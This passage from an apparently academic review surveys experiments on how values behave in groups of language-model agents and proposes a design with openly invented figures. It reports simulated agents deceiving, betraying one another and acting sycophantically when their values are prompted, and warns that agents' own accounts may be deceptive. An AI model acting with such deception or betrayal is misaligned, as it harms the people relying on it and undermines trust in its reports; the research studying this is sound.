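Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, changed the values of agents who had to live together. Their simulated community, CIVA, starts with 25 residents, all run by GPT-4o. Each day the residents choose one of three factories to work in, send messages, and can give away resources or attack one another. Those who can't pay a daily living cost of about one unit drop out. The researchers used prompts to strengthen or weaken one of Schwartz's ten values at a time, in all the residents or only some. They scored each run by its average population as a share of the original:

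score = (1/T) Σ Nₜ/N₀

where Nₜ is the population on day t, N₀ is the initial population and T is the number of days.

Weakening benevolence or security in everyone quickly caused the population to collapse, and strengthening power or stimulation kept it low, but weakening tradition made the community more robust. Survival shifted sharply when benevolence was weakened in about a quarter of residents, or when power was strengthened in about three quarters. These thresholds are approximate because the researchers tested only five levels: 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of residents.

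The setting makes some decline likely whatever the residents value. The 25 residents need about 25 units a day in total, but the factories can initially produce at most 25, and the formula for their efficiency always keeps output below that maximum. Every community faced the same scarcity, so it can't explain the differences between them, but it may explain why benevolence mattered so much. Zhang and colleagues caution against applying the results to richer or better-regulated settings.

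GPT-5 searched the logs for behaviours such as deception, betrayal and power-seeking. Strengthening power correlated with more betrayal and deception (0.87 for both), and weakening it correlated with less of each (−0.87 and −0.97). Less intuitively, strengthening power also correlated with more cooperation (0.67), and strengthening benevolence with more sycophancy (0.79).

CIVA comes closest of the group experiments to having the data for a geometry of values. It reports how each value correlates with seven behaviours, and two values with similar correlations could count as close. Zhang and colleagues instead interpret each value's effects separately.

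Prompt effects remain a serious alternative explanation. A resident told to care less about others may attack because the prompt suggests it, and the researchers acknowledge that a prompt aimed at one value may also shift others. The experiment also does not separate a resident's response to its own prompt from its response to its neighbours. It would help to examine how unprompted residents behave as more of their neighbours receive the prompt.

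Models may also fail to adopt the values they are prompted with. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) gave about 1,200 simulated people value profiles from the World Values Survey and had them discuss topics such as retirement age and water limits for farmers. More than half failed to express their assigned values from the start, while only 2 to 7 per cent drifted from them later. Researchers who treated the assigned profiles as the members' values would have mistaken most of this initial failure for an effect of the group. Zhang and colleagues checked their prompts with values questionnaires, but a model's answers to a questionnaire can differ from its behaviour.

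### Passing a value from one agent to another

Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, traced how a change in one agent's expressed values spreads to others. They wrote ten yes-or-no questions for each of 56 values from Schwartz's survey, and a language model scored the answers from 0 (rejection) to 10 (endorsement). An agent answered after reading responses from five others, some of which had prompts to endorse or reject the value strongly. The researchers then fitted a line:

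y = βx + c

Here x is the average score of the responses the agent read and y is the agent's own score. If β is 0.5, raising the average by 2 points raises the agent's score by 1.

The average β ranged from 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B. β also differed widely between values. The researchers followed three values through a layered network, with β's of 0.98, 0.59 and 0.28. If the line held exactly at every layer, three layers would preserve 94 per cent of a change in the first value and only 2 per cent of a change in the last. The measured effects broadly followed this pattern, with changes in high-β values persisting and low-β values soon returning to normal. A change also had more influence if it started with a central agent, and less if that agent also read many unaffected responses.

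Liu and colleagues measured the effect on the whole network by dividing the absolute change in the final agents' scores by the size of the original push. Absolute changes can't cancel out, so random variation would also count as an effect. Repeated runs without a push would show how large that variation is. β measures conformity, but it doesn't separate persuasion from imitation.

In each test, the agents answered questions only about the value the researchers had changed. The results therefore don't show whether a push towards power also raises achievement or lowers benevolence in the group. Asking about all 56 values after every push would produce a table of how they move together, or a value geometry.

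Agents also need to recognise one another's values to respond to them. *How Well Can a Large Language Model Infer the Value Representations Expressed*, presented at ICLR 2026, tested this with pairs of instances of the same model. One instance wrote a text expressing a value within one of four kinds of relationship: sharing as a community, keeping things even, following rank, or trading. The other had to name the value. Models from the Gemini, GPT, Llama and Mistral families generally did well, but had the most trouble with self-enhancement values, especially in communal relationships.

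This tests knowledge about values and produces an accuracy score. We could also infer a geometry from the mistakes. For example, an instance that often confuses power with achievement but never with benevolence is treating power and achievement as close. Conformity is not an issue because the instances make no joint decision, but obvious wording could make a value easy to recognise. Comparing pairs of instances from the same model with pairs from different models would show whether instances of one model understand each other unusually well.

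### Why activation methods stop at the member

All these group results come from behaviour. A group has no layers of its own, so it has no activations to probe or steer. Researchers can still study the activations of an individual agent while it takes part in a group. For example, *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) describes using a probe to measure how strongly an agent's activations encode something like risk.

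A mixture-of-experts model makes a helpful contrast because it also has many parts. At each layer, the selected experts E₁, E₂ and so on process a token's activations h, and the model adds their weighted outputs to the residual stream:

h′ = h + g₁E₁(h) + g₂E₂(h) + …

The g's are the weights. Every later layer uses the combined result h′, so a direction in this shared space can affect everything that follows.

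Each member of a group has its own activation vector h. Averaging the members' activations would make sense only for copies of one model, and even then no layer would take the average as input. Steering the group would mean steering each copy separately.

Members usually influence one another through text, so two internal states that lead a member to write the same message have the same effect on its readers. A value direction can therefore be prominent inside a member without influencing the group, if nothing the member writes depends on it.

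A group's priorities can also lie outside its members' activations. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which six agents kept their identities, memories and routines in text files that they could edit. The system repeatedly fed these files back into the models. Adding "never delay a release" to such a file could change what a team does without changing any model's weights. Roles and tools also affect what a team does. If the software lets a safety reviewer block any release, the team will act more cautiously even if no other agent knows about the rule.

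Researchers therefore have to infer a group's values from its messages, files and tool use as well as its decisions. Najarro and colleagues also suggest asking the agents about their choices, but warn that their answers can be incomplete or deceptive and need checking against other evidence.

No published study appears to have compared value directions inside the members with the value geometry of their group. Abootorabi and colleagues compared value directions only within single models, and Liu and colleagues describe the link between expressed values and internal representations as an open problem. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports the nearest experiment. The researchers extracted a sycophancy direction from Llama 3 8B, steered agents away from it and returned them to the group to test whether sycophancy makes interacting agents' outputs more alike. The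 experiment connects a direction inside the members to the group's behaviour, but it covers a single tendency rather than how values are arranged relative to one another.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) could compare the angles between value directions inside a member with the distances between values inferred from the group's choices. The missing comparison between a group and its members therefore doesn't require group activations.

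### An illustrative design

A first step would be to compare members and groups by behaviour alone. The following illustrative design uses invented numbers.

Three agents, A, B and C, run on different models and advise a town council. The researchers write 60 situations, each with ten proposals that serve Schwartz's ten values. Each agent ranks the proposals alone. The agents then discuss them and privately submit final rankings. A program averages these to give the group's ranking.

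Two values are close if their ranks rise and fall together across the situations. The distance between them is 1 − r, where r is the correlation between their ranks. This gives a table of 45 distances for each agent and another for the group.

The researchers run everything twice, starting new conversations each time. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), beliefs inferred from one stretch of reasoning usually predicted answers that continued that reasoning better than answers that followed different reasoning. Reusing part of a conversation could therefore make the two runs agree too well. The researchers also shuffle the value names to measure how much agreement to expect by chance.

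| Comparison | RSA (invented) |
|---|---|
| Group and its repeat | 0.80 |
| Each agent and its repeat | 0.85 |
| Group and A | 0.60 |
| Group and B | 0.45 |
| Group and C | 0.40 |
| Group and the average of the solo rankings | 0.70 |
| Level that 5 per cent of shuffles exceed | 0.25 |

The average of the solo rankings shows what pooling would produce without any discussion. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines models' moral scores similarly, but with a more elaborate rule. Here the average of the solo rankings scores 0.70, which is well above chance and not far below the 0.80 between two runs of the same group. Pooling would explain most of the group's geometry, and discussion would play a fairly small role. The researchers would also compare the average rank of each value, because the distances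 don't show which values rank highest.

The harder test is to replace C with a new agent, D, and predict what will change. Suppose A, B and C rank the universalism proposal 2nd, 3rd and 10th in one situation, for an average of 5. If D ranks it 4th, the average becomes 3. Repeating this for every proposal and situation predicts the new group's table before the group has met. For example, the predicted distance between universalism and security might fall from 1.3 to 0.9, while the measured distance falls from 1.2 to 1.0.

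The researchers then correlate the predicted and measured changes across all 45 pairs. If the correlation were 0.55 and only 5 per cent of shuffles produced one above 0.25, that would be good evidence that the members' geometries help determine the group's. As a check, the researchers replace C with another copy of C, which should change the table no more than an ordinary repeat does.

Several things could defeat the design:

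- Fixed rankings: An agent that ranks the values in the same order in every situation has no distances to compare, like the models that gave Zheng and colleagues identical Q-sorts. The situations must differ enough to change its priorities.
- Similar members: If C and D give nearly the same solo rankings, there is no change to predict. The researchers should choose D for its differences before the group meets.
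- Turn order: The group's ranking might simply follow the first speaker, as many verdicts did in the debates between GPT-4.1 and Claude. Simultaneous first answers and a rotating order would reveal this.
- Unequal prompts: If only the group prompt mentions consensus, the wording could cause the difference between solo and group rankings. Solo agents should get matching instructions and as many chances to revise.
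- No group ranking: If a team decides by majority vote, its preferences may form a cycle. The researchers would have to report the cycle instead of calculating distances.
- Reactions that appear only in company: An agent's solo rankings may not reveal how it responds to the others, just as a new agent's first word did not reveal which word a population would adopt. The researchers would then have to measure each agent's rankings after it had read different messages.
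- Group size: A prediction that works for three agents may fail for thirty. Llama's preference for "straight" reversed only in populations of six or more, so a test with three agents would have missed it.
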